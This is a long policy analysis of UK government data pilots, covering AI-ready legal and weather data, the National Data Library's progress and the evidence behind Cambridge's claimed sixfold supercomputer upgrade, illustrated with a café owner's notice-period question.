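2. The system turns the owner's question into numbers the same way and looks for the closest passages. This can find the right one even though the owner wrote "let go" and the Act refers to terminating a contract of employment.
3. The system gives those passages to the language model, which writes an answer from them and should cite the source.

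The right passage is section 86 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, which requires an employer to give at least one week's notice to someone who has worked there for between one month and two years. After that, the minimum is one week for each complete year, up to 12 weeks. The barista has worked there for five complete years, so the minimum is five weeks, which applies because it is slightly longer than the month in the contract.

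The project team is also interested in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools. The National Archives could run an MCP server that lists what an AI system can request, such as the current text of section 86. The system would then request that text directly instead of relying on a developer's old copy.

#### Where the answer can go wrong

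The next subsection of section 86 covers the notice an employee must give, which is one week however long they have worked there. It uses nearly the same words, so a search by meaning could easily return it. The owner would then get a confidently worded answer that cites a real provision but gives a notice period four weeks too short.

A system can also quote rules that no longer apply if it retrieves an old version of the law. The minimum notice periods have been stable for decades, but the rules on unfair dismissal have changed. Employees needed two years' service to bring an ordinary claim when Parliament passed the 1996 Act, one year from 1999 and two years again from 2012.

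The system can also quote a law too early. The Employment Rights Act 2025 is due to cut the qualifying period for ordinary unfair dismissal claims from two years to six months on 1 January 2027. Suppose the owner also dismisses a waiter who started in February 2026, giving him one week's notice on 28 December. He may have a claim because his job ends on 4 January. If he had left on 28 December, he probably would not have had one. The system needs the text of the new Act, the date each part starts and any transitional rules.

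A law also has a territorial extent, meaning the place where it applies. The 1996 Act mostly doesn't extend to Northern Ireland, which has its own employment legislation. The minimum notice periods there are the same, so a café owner in Belfast who was given an answer based on the 1996 Act could still get the correct notice period. The owner would get the wrong qualifying period for unfair dismissal, though, because employees in Northern Ireland generally need one year's service.

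A system that searches only statutes would miss part of the answer, which is in case law. Section 86 doesn't specify when the five weeks begin if the owner posts the barista's notice while she is on holiday. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that, unless the contract says otherwise, notice starts when the employee has read the letter or has had a reasonable chance to.

Better data would help with most of these problems. The National Archives could attach the extent, start date and version to every passage so that an AI system could reject the wrong passages. National Archives staff described something like this when consulted for the guidelines, with detailed tracking of versions and of the links between laws. However, they also said that publishers sometimes have to simplify structured information for AI, even if it loses some precision. This is risky with law, because losing a word such as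 "unless" can change what a provision means.

No change to the legislation data will give the system the terms of the barista's contract. If the contract provided for three months' notice, she would be owed three months, so the system would have to prompt the user for the contract's notice period.

### How accurate AI legal answers are

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), the best-known test of legal AI tools that retrieve their sources, tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on over 200 questions about American law. Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of the answers were false or cited a source that didn't support them. The test dates from 2024, and AI models have improved enormously since then, so these rates are probably much too high for today's best systems. Citing a source that doesn't support the answer still matters as a kind of error, because a genuine citation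 makes a wrong answer look safe.

AI did better in a later test. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, compared four AI products with lawyers on around 200 American legal research questions. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. So a fair comparison for the café owner is with the likely alternatives rather than with a perfect answer. Most small firms would otherwise ask a friend, search the web or guess, and few would pay a solicitor to look up a notice period.

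Neither test shows how well AI answers questions from British small businesses. The law was American, and the questions suited lawyers, who tend to include the relevant facts, but the café owner left out the barista's start date. A useful UK test would use questions in business owners' own words, leave out some facts, cover Scotland and Northern Ireland, and have employment lawyers judge whether the answers would have led the owner to do the right thing.

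### What the legal data project found

The kickstarter's first stage ended in April 2026. The Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026), published in June, described the National Archives' legal data as "already close to being AI ready". This is awkward for the project, since the January announcement had presented the data as the obstacle to affordable legal help for small firms.

GDS also decided not to rush into building a legal chatbot. Large technology companies with far more money were already working on the same problem, so a government chatbot might soon have been out of date. GDS saw a bigger opportunity in developing tools and standards for judging whether AI answers are trustworthy. This change of direction is sensible because a company selling a legal chatbot has an interest in a test that makes its product look good, while the government could set one that applies to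 every company.

So far, GDS has published little evidence of its own. It ran a hackathon on MCP with the business and justice departments for 40 lawyers, policymakers, data scientists and engineers. It reported that MCP made "a significant positive difference" to the quality of AI answers, but gave no error rates and didn't say which questions or models people used. In June the project was moving into an alpha phase, in which a team tries out possible solutions. There is no sign that the project has given small firms any legal guidance.

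Other AI projects have also used the National Archives' data. UKRI's earlier *Project Odyssey* aimed to add machine-readable labels to the same legislation and judgments, adapt language models to them, and build an app for people involved in court cases. On 16 September 2026, King's College London hosted a hackathon with Legislation Chat, an experimental tool that answers questions in plain English from the text of the law. Wilson and McGillivray (2026) explain in *Research into Practice* that the event grew out of a doctoral project with the National Archives rather than the kickstarter.

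One group at King's asked its demonstration chatbot the same question while posing as a lawyer, a researcher, a small-business owner and a member of the public. The chatbot changed its language for each role with little extra prompting. Another group tried a prototype search engine for judgments and found that short searches, such as the name of a case, worked much like an ordinary keyword search. Long descriptions of a situation made better use of the new technology, but users couldn't tell this from the screen. The group proposed a bigger search box that prompts users for missing details, which would help the café owner more than further work on data formats.

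### Information, advice and who is liable

Legal information explains what the law says in general, for example that minimum notice is one week for each year of service. Legal advice applies the law to someone's facts and recommends what to do, such as giving a barista five weeks' notice in person today. The distinction is easy to keep in a leaflet but hard to keep in a chatbot, because users can type in their facts and ask what to do. The UK government wanted businesses to understand how laws "apply to their individual circumstances", which seems close to legal advice.

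In England and Wales, anyone can give most kinds of legal advice, so a company doesn't need to be a law firm to offer it through a chatbot. Many providers add a disclaimer. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* (2025), a guide to how countries use AI in their courts, says its material is only general information and excludes liability for any loss from relying on it. The group working on legislation at King's suggested explaining the chatbot's limits and ending each conversation with the name of a legal charity. It also wanted to use visual cues from GOV.UK, which seems unwise because a page that looks official encourages people to trust the answer despite any disclaimer.

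If the café owner follows a bad answer and gives one week's notice, the owner still owes the barista for the other four weeks, which is around £2,000 at £500 a week. The chatbot's mistake is no defence. The owner could try to recover the money from the chatbot's provider, but would usually have to show that the provider had accepted responsibility for the answer and been careless. Courts can reject an unreasonable disclaimer, but the provider of a free service with a clear warning would be hard to sue. Few owners would bring a case over £2,000 unless they were fairly sure of winning.

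A solicitor who uses AI remains responsible for the result. In 2025 the High Court dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The claimant had found them using AI, and the court said his solicitor should have checked the research before relying on it. That year the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small unpaid debts. Its solicitors are accountable for what the system produces, and the system isn't allowed to suggest case law. An arrangement like this protects a small firm more than a general chatbot does, but only for the task it covers.

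### The £13.6 billion figure

No source was given for the claim that smaller businesses lose £13.6 billion a year to legal problems. Computer Weekly called the figure an estimate but did not say whose. It is also unclear when the figure dates from, what size of business it covers and what counts as failing to deal with a problem.

The figure isn't absurd. It comes to about £2,500 for each of the UK's roughly 5.5 million small and medium-sized businesses, a little more than the café owner's mistake would cost. But about three quarters of these businesses have no employees, so they would never make that mistake, and a few very large losses probably raise the average.

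Legal guidance could prevent only part of the loss. A builder whose customer refuses to pay may already know that the customer owes the money. The difficulty is the time and cost of recovering it. AI could help draft the letter or the claim, but better access to statutes wouldn't make much difference.

### Why weather data is hard to use

Most people get the weather from an app, after someone has done the difficult work of processing the output of a computer model. The model divides the country into squares. In the Met Office's detailed UK forecast, these are about 2 km wide, so around 61,000 cover the UK's land alone. For each square and each hour, the model produces values for temperature, wind, rain and much else, some of them at several heights.

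Weather data fits poorly in a spreadsheet. The Met Office's *Weather data for business* lists formats including CSV and three that few people outside meteorology have opened: NetCDF, GRIB and BUFR. NetCDF stores values in a block with several dimensions, such as latitude, longitude, height and time, and labels the units. GRIB uses numerical codes to pack gridded forecasts into small files, and software needs the right code tables to read them. BUFR does a similar job and is common for observations.

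These formats work well for scientists, who can extract one variable for a whole country in a single command. A council officer who wants to know the temperature at one junction at 3 a.m. has to do much more:

- find the grid square that contains the junction, which may mean converting between map coordinates
- choose the latest forecast and work out which hour it refers to, allowing for British Summer Time if necessary
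- pick the right temperature, since the air at head height and the road surface are different
- convert the units, so that 276.4 kelvin becomes 3.25°C.

Converting the data for AI means doing these steps once for everybody and recording them. The result might be a table of forecasts by postcode and hour, with plain column names, units and the time the forecast was made. An AI system could then look up a value for a user who doesn't know the NetCDF format. The table should also include the forecast's uncertainty, which a careless conversion would drop.

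#### The gritting example

Suppose gritting a route costs a council £2,000, and ice on the untreated road would cause £20,000 of damage and delay on average. If gritting prevents all of it, the council should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 10%. If the most likely road temperature is 1°C and the chance of ice is 15%, an AI system should recommend gritting, but it would probably advise against it if given only the temperature. The costs are invented, but most decisions about bad weather also depend on the chance of harm as well as the most likely outcome.

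Councils can already buy this kind of forecast without a kickstarter. The Met Office sells hourly forecasts of road temperature, water, snow and ice for up to five days ahead, as a CSV file or through a website, and lists gritting as a use. AI might improve on this by combining the forecast with a council's own records of cold spots, traffic and salt supplies, so that the council grits only the roads that need it. The Met Office doesn't hold most of those records, so the council would have to prepare them too.

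The café is an even weaker example. Its owner can find out for free whether tomorrow will be hot. To know how many extra ice creams to buy, the owner would need several years of sales figures to compare with past weather, and converting Met Office files won't provide those figures.

#### What the weather project has produced

The Met Office has made its data easier to use, though it isn't clear that the kickstarter was the reason. In December 2025, before the announcement, it released a prototype dataset called Crowd-Grid. The dataset combines official readings with ones from the public and shows the weather in 1 km squares, including in built-up areas, according to CEDA's *Improved local UK weather data freely available* (2025). The Met Office also has a Climate Data Portal that people can use without specialist mapping software.

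Commercial platforms now also carry some Met Office forecasts. The Met Office's *Third party data channels* lists public test versions of its 2 km UK and 10 km global forecasts on Microsoft's Planetary Computer, still as NetCDF files. The Met Office also offers forecasts for small postcode areas on Snowflake, a data platform for businesses. These are much closer to what a café or council could use. The Met Office says the Microsoft release is for non-experts as well as researchers, but doesn't describe it as part of the kickstarter.

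The project was also supposed to get computing time, unlike the other kickstarters. Training a model to predict ice on individual roads might need a supercomputer, but converting files into a simple table doesn't. The government didn't say which task the computing time was for, which machine the project would use or how much time it would get.

As of early December 2026, neither the Met Office nor GDS seems to have published a converted dataset, a trial with a council or any other result under the project's name. The National Data Library's October roadmap doesn't mention the weather project or the legal one. It lists more than 70 new pages that guide people to popular public datasets, including some about the environment, and the removal of over 60,000 broken links. "AI features" appear only in its list of long-term aims, which the roadmap says are not confirmed commitments.

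## What the pilots tested and what became of them

The legal and weather projects could both do everything the government asked of them without saving a single business any money. A pilot is a small trial that comes before a decision on whether to do something widely, and it can establish quite different things. A successful energy pilot, for example, could mean any of these:

- It is technically possible. Staff can match HMRC, DWP and DESNZ records well enough to pick out individual households.
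- It is lawful. Each department has the power to share its data, and the planned use complies with data protection law.
- People want it. Suppliers would use the results and households would accept the help.
- It is effective. More struggling households get help than would have got it anyway.
- It is worth the cost. The extra help justifies the money, compared with other ways of spending it.

The table compares these with what the UK government said in January about each kickstarter.

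| Project | What the government wanted to find out | What an answer could show |
|---|---|---|
| Energy bills | Whether connected data makes it easier to identify households in need | Technically possible |
| Health paperwork | Whether bringing information together means people repeat themselves less | Technically possible, and effective if someone counts the repeats |
| Social care data | Whether putting the data in one accessible place helps those who need it | Wanted by users |
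| Legal data | How to make the National Archives' data AI-ready | Technically possible |
| Weather data | Where Met Office data and AI tools could help more organisations | Wanted by users |

None of the descriptions mentions value for money or legality, although the energy project turned out to need new regulations. By early December 2026, the social care service was in use, the legal project had moved to its next phase, and the other three had no published results.

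### Test, learn and grow

The government calls its preferred way of running pilots "test, learn and grow". It developed from a £100 million fund that Pat McFadden, then the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, announced in December 2024. A small team of officials, front-line staff and specialists takes on one problem in one place. The team tries a rough solution, sees what goes wrong, changes it and tries again. Other places then adopt what worked.

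Testing on a small scale limits the damage from mistakes. If the NHS had tried out its care.data publicity in one county, it might have learned before it lost the public's trust nationally that patients didn't realise they could opt out.

The method has two weaknesses. A team that changes its solution every fortnight gets results from several versions, so it still needs to test the final one. The results are also only reliable if the version rolled out is the one the team tested. HMRC changed its child benefit checks between the pilot and the rollout, so the pilot's results were a poor guide to the rollout.

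The kickstarters look like the "test" stage of this method, but the January update doesn't say what a project must achieve before the government expands it, or who decides.

### Why effectiveness needs a comparison

Suppose officials use linked data to find 1,000 households that are behind on their energy bills in January, and give each of them a discount. By July, 30% have caught up. Some may have caught up anyway, since people use less heating in summer and some households were only behind because of one bad month. If 28% of similar households without the discount also caught up, the discount helped only about 20 of the 300 households that caught up.

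Officials could get a fair comparison by choosing at random which households receive the discount first. They would need about 8,000 households in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 28% versus 30%.

Even that would only test the discount. To find out what the linked records add, officials would have to compare the households identified from those records with those already identified through the Warm Home Discount.

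A team also needs to choose its measure of success in advance. If it tracks 20 unrelated measures and the project affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant change (1 − 0.95²⁰). The team could then report whichever one had improved.

In June 2026, the government launched another kickstarter, an early years project that will explore how to connect information from health visitors, schools and childcare providers. It will start in Leeds, Hammersmith and Fulham, and the Liverpool City Region. According to the press release *Faster support for children to get school ready*, 32% of children start school without the basic skills they need, rising to 48% of those eligible for free school meals.

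Unlike the first five projects, this one has an obvious measure, the share of five-year-olds who reach a good level of development. The government wants to raise that share from 67.7% to 75% by 2028. But it is also spending almost £1 billion on up to 1,000 family hubs with the same goal, so a rise in Leeds would not by itself show whether better data sharing helped.

Comparing Leeds with councils outside the project would be better, but councils that volunteer may already be more committed to early years services. The press release invites more councils to sign up, so the government could draw lots to decide which volunteers start first and use the others as a comparison while they wait. The press release does not mention doing this.

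### The National Data Library since January

In January the government promised more details of the National Data Library (NDL) in spring 2026. It published them on 5 June with the early years project. O'Malley noted in *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is* that on the same day the government renamed its "long-neglected" data portal, data.gov.uk, the National Data Library. An official page about the NDL's advisers dates the launch to June 2025, probably by mistake.

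The June announcement committed the government to turning the portal into "a single trusted gateway" to high-quality public data. It said the early years work "could help inform" a new collection, but set no deadline, budget or target for the number of datasets. The January update had suggested much more when it discussed "systemic reform across the public sector".

Staff have since improved the portal. In June they tested 250,260 links and found possible errors in 89,217. By November they had cut the share of broken links from over 30% to about 7%, according to Lanman and Panayotova. Much of the improvement came from deleting links to data that no longer exists, which saves users time but doesn't give them more data. About 80% of the listings come from "harvesters", programs that copy details from other websites and often can't show accurately when a dataset was last updated. The team has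 started to redesign them.

Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked in October how many datasets the NDL had made available to accredited researchers and commercial developers, and how long they typically waited for access. Stephanie Peacock told Parliament that the portal had over 80 new collection pages and listed more than 46,000 other datasets, but she gave no waiting time. The government doesn't track discussions where a publisher has to grant a licence, so it can't tell whether the NDL is making the more restricted data, where delays are most likely, any easier to get.

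#### How the money is being spent

The government doesn't appear to have published a breakdown of the £100 million. A minister told Parliament in June 2025 that the NDL had £9.6 million for 2025/26, with later funding to come from the spending review. If the £100 million covers the following three years evenly, the budget has more than tripled to about £33 million a year. That is a lot for a catalogue of links, so much of it presumably pays for other work, such as the kickstarters. But it is only about 0.13% of the £26 billion that DSIT says the public sector spends on digital technology each year, too little to replace old systems in many departments.

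#### What the new government has kept and changed

Burnham's government has kept the NDL's name, the portal and the plan to improve it. The main change is in who runs it. In March, when asked what had happened since the 2025 review of digital government, Murray said that the government had "united digital, data, and AI teams into one centre", according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026). Four months later, the new government put AI policy in one department and digital and data policy in another. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) warned that this could make good decisions harder. The split matters particularly for the legal and weather projects, because they involve both policy areas.

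The NDL's group of outside advisers also ended in September, a year after DSIT set it up. Its members included Ben Goldacre and Cathie Sudlow, two prominent experts on health data. The group had a formal role in challenging decisions but no power to make them. The UK government says the programme still draws on external experts.

The more ambitious work on joining up data is now happening alongside the NDL. Durkee and colleagues describe plans for "reference spines", shared ways to confirm that records in different systems refer to the same person, organisation or place. Properties already have the Unique Property Reference Number, although public bodies don't use it consistently. Organisations have no widely used equivalent. A spine for people would help the energy project far more than a better portal would. The government was due to publish a Strategic Data Roadmap, partly based on this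 work, in the autumn, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December.

Researchers have the most reason to be disappointed. In 2024, seven years after the Digital Economy Act, the MPs on the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee complained that researchers still couldn't join data as they needed to. The committee asked for a new data-sharing programme with clear deliverables. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers reject MPs’ proposals on cross-department data sharing*, ministers replied that they were developing something more comprehensive and pointed to the NDL. But researchers can't use the NDL's aggregated data to follow the same people from one dataset to another.

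### The record of earlier schemes

In January the government named several data schemes that were "already delivering". Two of them are useful comparisons for the kickstarters.

#### Better Outcomes through Linked Data

The Ministry of Justice has led Better Outcomes through Linked Data (BOLD) since 2021, with about £20 million from a Treasury fund for projects involving several departments. Its pilots cover reoffending, homelessness, drug and alcohol misuse, and support for victims. In 2024 its analysts estimated that about 193,000 children in England and Wales had a parent in prison at some point during a year.

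Officials could use this estimate to plan support for these children, but it doesn't show that any child has received more help. The January update says BOLD connects data "to improve services" but gives no results or benefit figure to check. BOLD shows that departments can link their sensitive records, which is mainly what the energy project set out to learn.

#### The National Underground Asset Register

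The January update does give a figure for the National Underground Asset Register, the shared map of buried pipes and cables. It says the register is "creating over £400 million of economic growth per year", without explaining the calculation. Earlier government publicity presented the figure as a forecast of what the register would bring once it was fully operational, so the update's present tense makes a forecast sound like a measured result. The forecast combined the benefits of less time spent collecting plans from each owner, fewer accidents and less disruption.

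The government has estimated that diggers hit pipes and cables about 60,000 times a year, at a total cost of £2.4 billion, or £40,000 each time. To meet the forecast through avoided accidents alone, the register would have to prevent roughly 10,000 a year, or one in six. Time savings would reduce the number needed. Preventing that many is plausible, since a crew that can see a gas main on a map is less likely to dig through it, but some accidents happen because the map is wrong or the crew is careless.

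"Growth" is also a misleading word for a saving of £400 million every year. The saving would make the economy about £400 million larger than it would otherwise have been, but that difference wouldn't increase by another £400 million each year.

The register would be easier to evaluate than most data schemes, because accidents can be counted and some regions got access before others. The government could compare how accident rates changed in the early and late regions. The benefits of the health paperwork project would be much harder to measure, because nobody has counted how often people repeat themselves now.

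### Why data pilots struggle to become services

A pilot team can ask a colleague to extract one file from an old computer system and spend a month cleaning it, but a national service needs the same data every week for years and can't rely on manual extraction. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), published in June, found that outdated systems are common across the public sector and make it harder for services to exchange data. In 2019, the National Audit Office found that departments tended to tolerate poor-quality data and work around it, which is also much easier in a pilot.

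Departments often have little reason to pay for the improvements. Suppose HMRC could save DWP, DESNZ and councils £10 million by spending £5 million to correct its address records. The public would gain, but HMRC would be £5 million worse off. Durkee and colleagues acknowledge that organisations focus on their own services and find it difficult to invest in data that mostly benefits others.

Officials also worry about the risk. A study covered in Global Government Forum's *Formal data sharing mandates should be introduced in UK public sector* lists attitudes to risk among the obstacles, along with weak leadership and a shortage of money. The study found no "critical 'senior' mass of genuine support" for reform. Under a formal mandate to share data, reluctant officials could no longer refuse just to be safe. But a mandate wouldn't have been enough for the energy project, which also had to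 wait for ministers to add two departments to a legal list.

The committee's other criticisms also apply to the kickstarters. It said the government had no detailed, measurable plan for digital services, and that its roadmap needed overall measures of progress. It also criticised optimistic figures, such as the £45 billion a year that digitisation is supposed to save, because officials learn from them that over-optimism is rewarded more than honesty. The £400 million claim for the underground register is a smaller example of this optimism.

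Reorganisation has made all this harder. According to Local Government Lawyer, the committee said moving GDS from the Cabinet Office to DSIT had "hamstrung" delivery. Seven weeks after the report came out, the new government moved GDS again.

UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) describes a mixed reply from the government in October. The government agreed to develop a strategy for relying less on individual technology suppliers, but said it couldn't publish annual figures for digital spending because its financial systems don't allow it. It said it would consider how to improve this "over time". It didn't respond to the committee's call for a chief digital officer at the most senior level of the civil service. Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, called on ministers to reconsider and create clear leadership.

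The government promised a plan by the end of 2026 for setting up a taskforce to coordinate the replacement of old systems. This is the most useful commitment in the reply, since almost any service that grew out of the kickstarters would depend on those systems. But the taskforce doesn't exist yet, and the reply did nothing to change departments' incentive to spend their money on their own services first.

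## What the sixfold increase measures

Unlike the data pilots, the Cambridge supercomputer had a numerical target of six times the capacity by spring 2026. The target came without a starting figure or a unit, so it can only be interpreted by comparing the old and new machines on each measure and seeing which ones differ by a factor of six.

### Six times what

DSIT put out a separate press release about the supercomputer on 26 January. The UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) applies the increase in one place to "the AI Research Resource supercomputing capacity at Cambridge" and in another to "one of the UK's leading supercomputing centres". The two have very different starting points. Cambridge's part of the AIRR was a single machine, Dawn, but the centre runs much more. Before Dawn, it had about 3,000 ordinary servers and a large stock of Nvidia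 chips, its director, Paul Calleja, told DCD, a trade publication about data centres.

More versions of the sixfold claim appeared when the new machine, Zenith, launched in June. Cambridge University Hospitals' *Trust welcomes enhanced AI power to benefit healthcare* says that Zenith raises "Cambridge's supercomputing power six-fold". National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* reports that the companies that built Zenith said it had six times the performance of its predecessor.

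It also matters whether Zenith adds to Dawn or replaces it. For a sixfold increase, Zenith needs five times Dawn's capacity if Dawn keeps running, or six times if it doesn't. In January, a Dell executive spoke of putting the new chips "into the DAWN supercomputer", which sounds like an addition, but by June the hospital trust was calling Zenith a replacement.

Dawn is the most natural baseline for the sixfold increase, because it was all the AIRR had at Cambridge. The comparisons below use that baseline, which is also more favourable to the government than using the whole centre.

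DSIT provided £16 million of the £36 million in funding and UKRI provided £20 million, according to Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*. The UKRI money was presumably for the National Compute Resource (NCR), a group of research computers separate from the AIRR. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* asks researchers to credit both programmes for funding Zenith. Some of Zenith's computing time may therefore go to people outside the AIRR, but there is no published split. If the time were divided in proportion to the funding, NCR users would get more than half.

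### How to measure a supercomputer

Supercomputer speed is usually given in FLOP/s, the number of calculations a computer can do each second with numbers that have a decimal point. A petaflop/s is a million billion calculations per second, and an exaflop/s is 1,000 times that. A figure in exaflop/s means little by itself because it depends on the precision of the numbers and on whether the speed is measured or theoretical.

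Precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each number. With 64 bits, it can keep about 16 significant digits. With 8 bits, it can represent at most 256 different values. In one common 8-bit format, the air temperature of 276.4 kelvin from the gritting example would round to 288, which turns 3°C into 15°C.

AI developers reduce this problem by rescaling the numbers first, and a model's answer depends on so many numbers that small errors tend to matter little. Small errors matter more in many scientific simulations, because each step starts from the results of the last one and errors can build up.

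Chips do low-precision calculations much faster than high-precision ones. Sunrise, a machine with the same type of chip as Zenith, reaches about 6 exaflop/s at 8 bits but only about 50 petaflop/s at 64 bits, according to Computer Weekly's *Nuclear Fusion HPC*. The 8-bit figure is more than 100 times the 64-bit figure.

Some chips have another shortcut, called sparsity. If two out of every four numbers in part of a model are zero, the chip can skip them and work up to twice as fast. Manufacturers often advertise the doubled figure, but most models don't have zeros in the right places unless a developer has put them there.

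Theoretical peak is the speed a computer would reach if every part of every chip were busy all the time. It can be calculated without running a program. In practice, chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so real programs run below the peak, sometimes far below it.

Linpack measures a computer's actual speed at solving an enormous set of simultaneous equations at 64-bit precision. TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, ranks machines by their Linpack score. The Chinese machine at the top of the June 2026 list reached about 80% of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). A Linpack score is harder to inflate than a peak figure, but the test resembles an engineering simulation more than AI training.

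### How many chips Zenith has

Both Cambridge machines do most of their work on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once. Dawn has 1,024 Intel GPUs in 256 servers, or nodes. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a parliamentary answer of 27 April, gives the same number for July 2025 and April 2026.

Each Zenith node has eight AMD Instinct MI355X GPUs and two 64-core CPUs. Neither the government nor the university appears to have published the number of nodes. The day after the launch, DCD's *Cambridge University launches £36m Zenith supercomputer* (2026) reported that the precise specifications "have not been revealed".

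Zenith's Linpack entry in the TOP500 lists 156,672 cores, a total that includes the 256 compute units in each GPU. A node therefore counts as 8 × 256 + 2 × 64 = 2,176 cores. Dividing 156,672 by 2,176 gives exactly 72, which suggests that the entry covers 72 nodes, or 576 GPUs.

The size of the test also points to 576 GPUs. Zenith solved about 4.6 million equations, and the grid of numbers in those equations fills about 173 terabytes. 576 GPUs with 288 GiB of memory each can hold about 178 terabytes, so the grid would have nearly filled their memory.

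But the test used 576 GPUs, and Zenith may have more. TOP500 ranks Zenith 68th, just below Sunrise, and lists the same cores, Linpack score and theoretical peak for both. Sunrise has 672 GPUs, according to UKAEA's *SUNRISE*, so its entry leaves out 96 of them.

The University of Cambridge operates Sunrise, but the machine belongs to the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which will use it for fusion research. The energy department paid the £45 million cost, so Sunrise shouldn't count towards the AIRR or the Cambridge expansion. On 10 June, AMD (2026) described it as "being built now". The matching scores for Sunrise and Zenith probably come from one test used for both machines, most likely run on Zenith.

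The budget also suggests that Zenith isn't much bigger than 576 GPUs. Sunrise cost about £67,000 per GPU, including its storage and a cluster of ordinary processors. At that price, the £36 million budget would buy about 540 GPUs. Cambridge may have got a better deal or already had some of the equipment, but a machine twice the size would have had to cost less than half as much per GPU as Sunrise.

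### Zenith compared with Dawn

The table assumes that Zenith has 576 GPUs. The 64-bit figures come from the entry for Zenith and from TOP500's *Dawn*. The others are the number of GPUs multiplied by the manufacturer's rating for each GPU. Intel rates each of Dawn's GPUs at about 0.83 petaflop/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit whole numbers. AMD rates the MI355X at about 2.5 petaflop/s at 16 bits and 5 at 8 bits (10 with sparsity).

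| Measure | Dawn | Zenith | Zenith ÷ Dawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 1,024 | 576 | 0.56 |
| Theoretical peak, 64-bit (petaflop/s) | 53.85 | 46.16 | 0.86 |
| Linpack score, 64-bit (petaflop/s) | 19.46 | 34.77 | 1.8 |
| Theoretical peak, 16-bit (petaflop/s) | 850 | 1,450 | 1.7 |
| Theoretical peak, 8-bit (petaflop/s) | 1,700 | 2,900 | 1.7 |
| Theoretical peak, 8-bit, with sparsity on Zenith only (petaflop/s) | 1,700 | 5,800 | 3.4 |

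None of these ratios is close to six, and Zenith is behind Dawn on two of the measures. The number of GPUs matters because the AIRR awards time in GPU hours. If Zenith has 576 GPUs, it offers 44% fewer GPU hours a year than Dawn did. But each hour provides about three times as many 16-bit calculations, so an applicant who used to ask for 9,000 hours could probably manage with 3,000.

The 64-bit peak is also misleading by itself. Dawn had the higher peak but reached only 36% of it in the Linpack test, while Zenith reached 75% of its own, so Zenith's measured speed is 1.8 times Dawn's. If AI programs also get closer to the peak on Zenith than they did on Dawn, the gain for AI work will be greater than the factor of 1.7 in the table. There don't seem to be any published tests of the same AI model on both machines, which would be the best evidence.

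Zenith also has advantages that a speed figure doesn't measure. Each Zenith node has about 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory, compared with about 0.5 on a Dawn node. A model with a trillion 8-bit numbers, which takes up one terabyte, would fit on one Zenith node but need at least two of Dawn's. Zenith's software may also be easier to use. The university says programs written for Nvidia GPUs in PyTorch, a popular AI toolkit, generally run on Zenith unchanged.

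### Where the six could come from

No official source appears to explain the sixfold figure, but two calculations come out near six.

One way to get a factor of six is to compare a single GPU from each machine. An MI355X reaches about 10 petaflop/s at 8 bits with sparsity, and one of Dawn's GPUs reaches about 1.7 at 8 bits. This would justify saying that each chip is six times as powerful, but not that the capacity at Cambridge is, because Zenith seems to have far fewer chips.

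The other comparison covers whole machines but mixes precisions. Zenith's 5.8 exaflop/s is about six times the 1 exaflop/s that *UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial tally, gives for Dawn. Dawn's 16-bit peak of 0.85 exaflop/s rounds to 1. When Dawn launched, Dell (2023) also based a claim about its speed on its theoretical 16-bit peak. Comparing an old machine's 16-bit figure to a new machine's 8-bit figure with sparsity makes the new one look four times better than a like-for-like comparison would.

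Zenith may also be much larger than its Linpack entry suggests. To reach six times Dawn's 8-bit peak, even with sparsity, it would need about 1,020 GPUs. The cost per GPU would then be £35,000, roughly half that of Sunrise, which is unlikely but can't be ruled out.

The sixfold increase probably refers to theoretical performance on low-precision AI work. It is almost certainly not based on the Linpack score, because six times Dawn's score is 117 petaflop/s, which would take more than 1,900 GPUs like Zenith's. A budget of £36 million would leave less than £19,000 for each GPU and its share of all other costs. For research groups that run 64-bit simulations, the increase is likely to be closer to a doubling.

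### The effect on national capacity

The government measures the AIRR in "AI exaflops". The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) explains an exaflop by analogy with a billion people using calculators, but doesn't state the precision. The figures for Isambard-AI, the AIRR's much larger machine in Bristol, imply 8-bit precision with sparsity. Nvidia rates each of the machine's 5,448 Nvidia chips at 3.958 petaflop/s on that basis, for a total of 21.6 exaflop/s. A slide in *STFC DRI Overview* (Rooke, 2025), from the public body that manages the programme, lists Isambard-AI at 21 exaflops.

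Isambard-AI and Dawn together provide 23 AI exaflops, according to insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK*. Isambard-AI accounts for about 21 of these, which leaves about 2 for Dawn, consistent with Dawn's 8-bit peak of 1.7. The roadmap lists only 21 for the whole AIRR in 2025, so its figure may exclude Dawn.

If Cambridge's 2 AI exaflops really became 12, the national total would rise from 23 to 33, about 1.4 times its current level. With Zenith's 576 GPUs added and Dawn removed from the AIRR, the total would be about 27, or 1.2 times the current level. The increase is even smaller on Linpack, where replacing Dawn with Zenith raises the combined score of the two AIRR machines from 236 to 251 petaflop/s, or 6%. Both scores include Isambard-AI's 216.5 petaflop/s from the June 2026 list by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026).

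The expansion is therefore worth having for Cambridge but fairly minor for the country. The government wants the AIRR to reach 420 AI exaflops by 2030, and Zenith would supply 1% to 3% of that.

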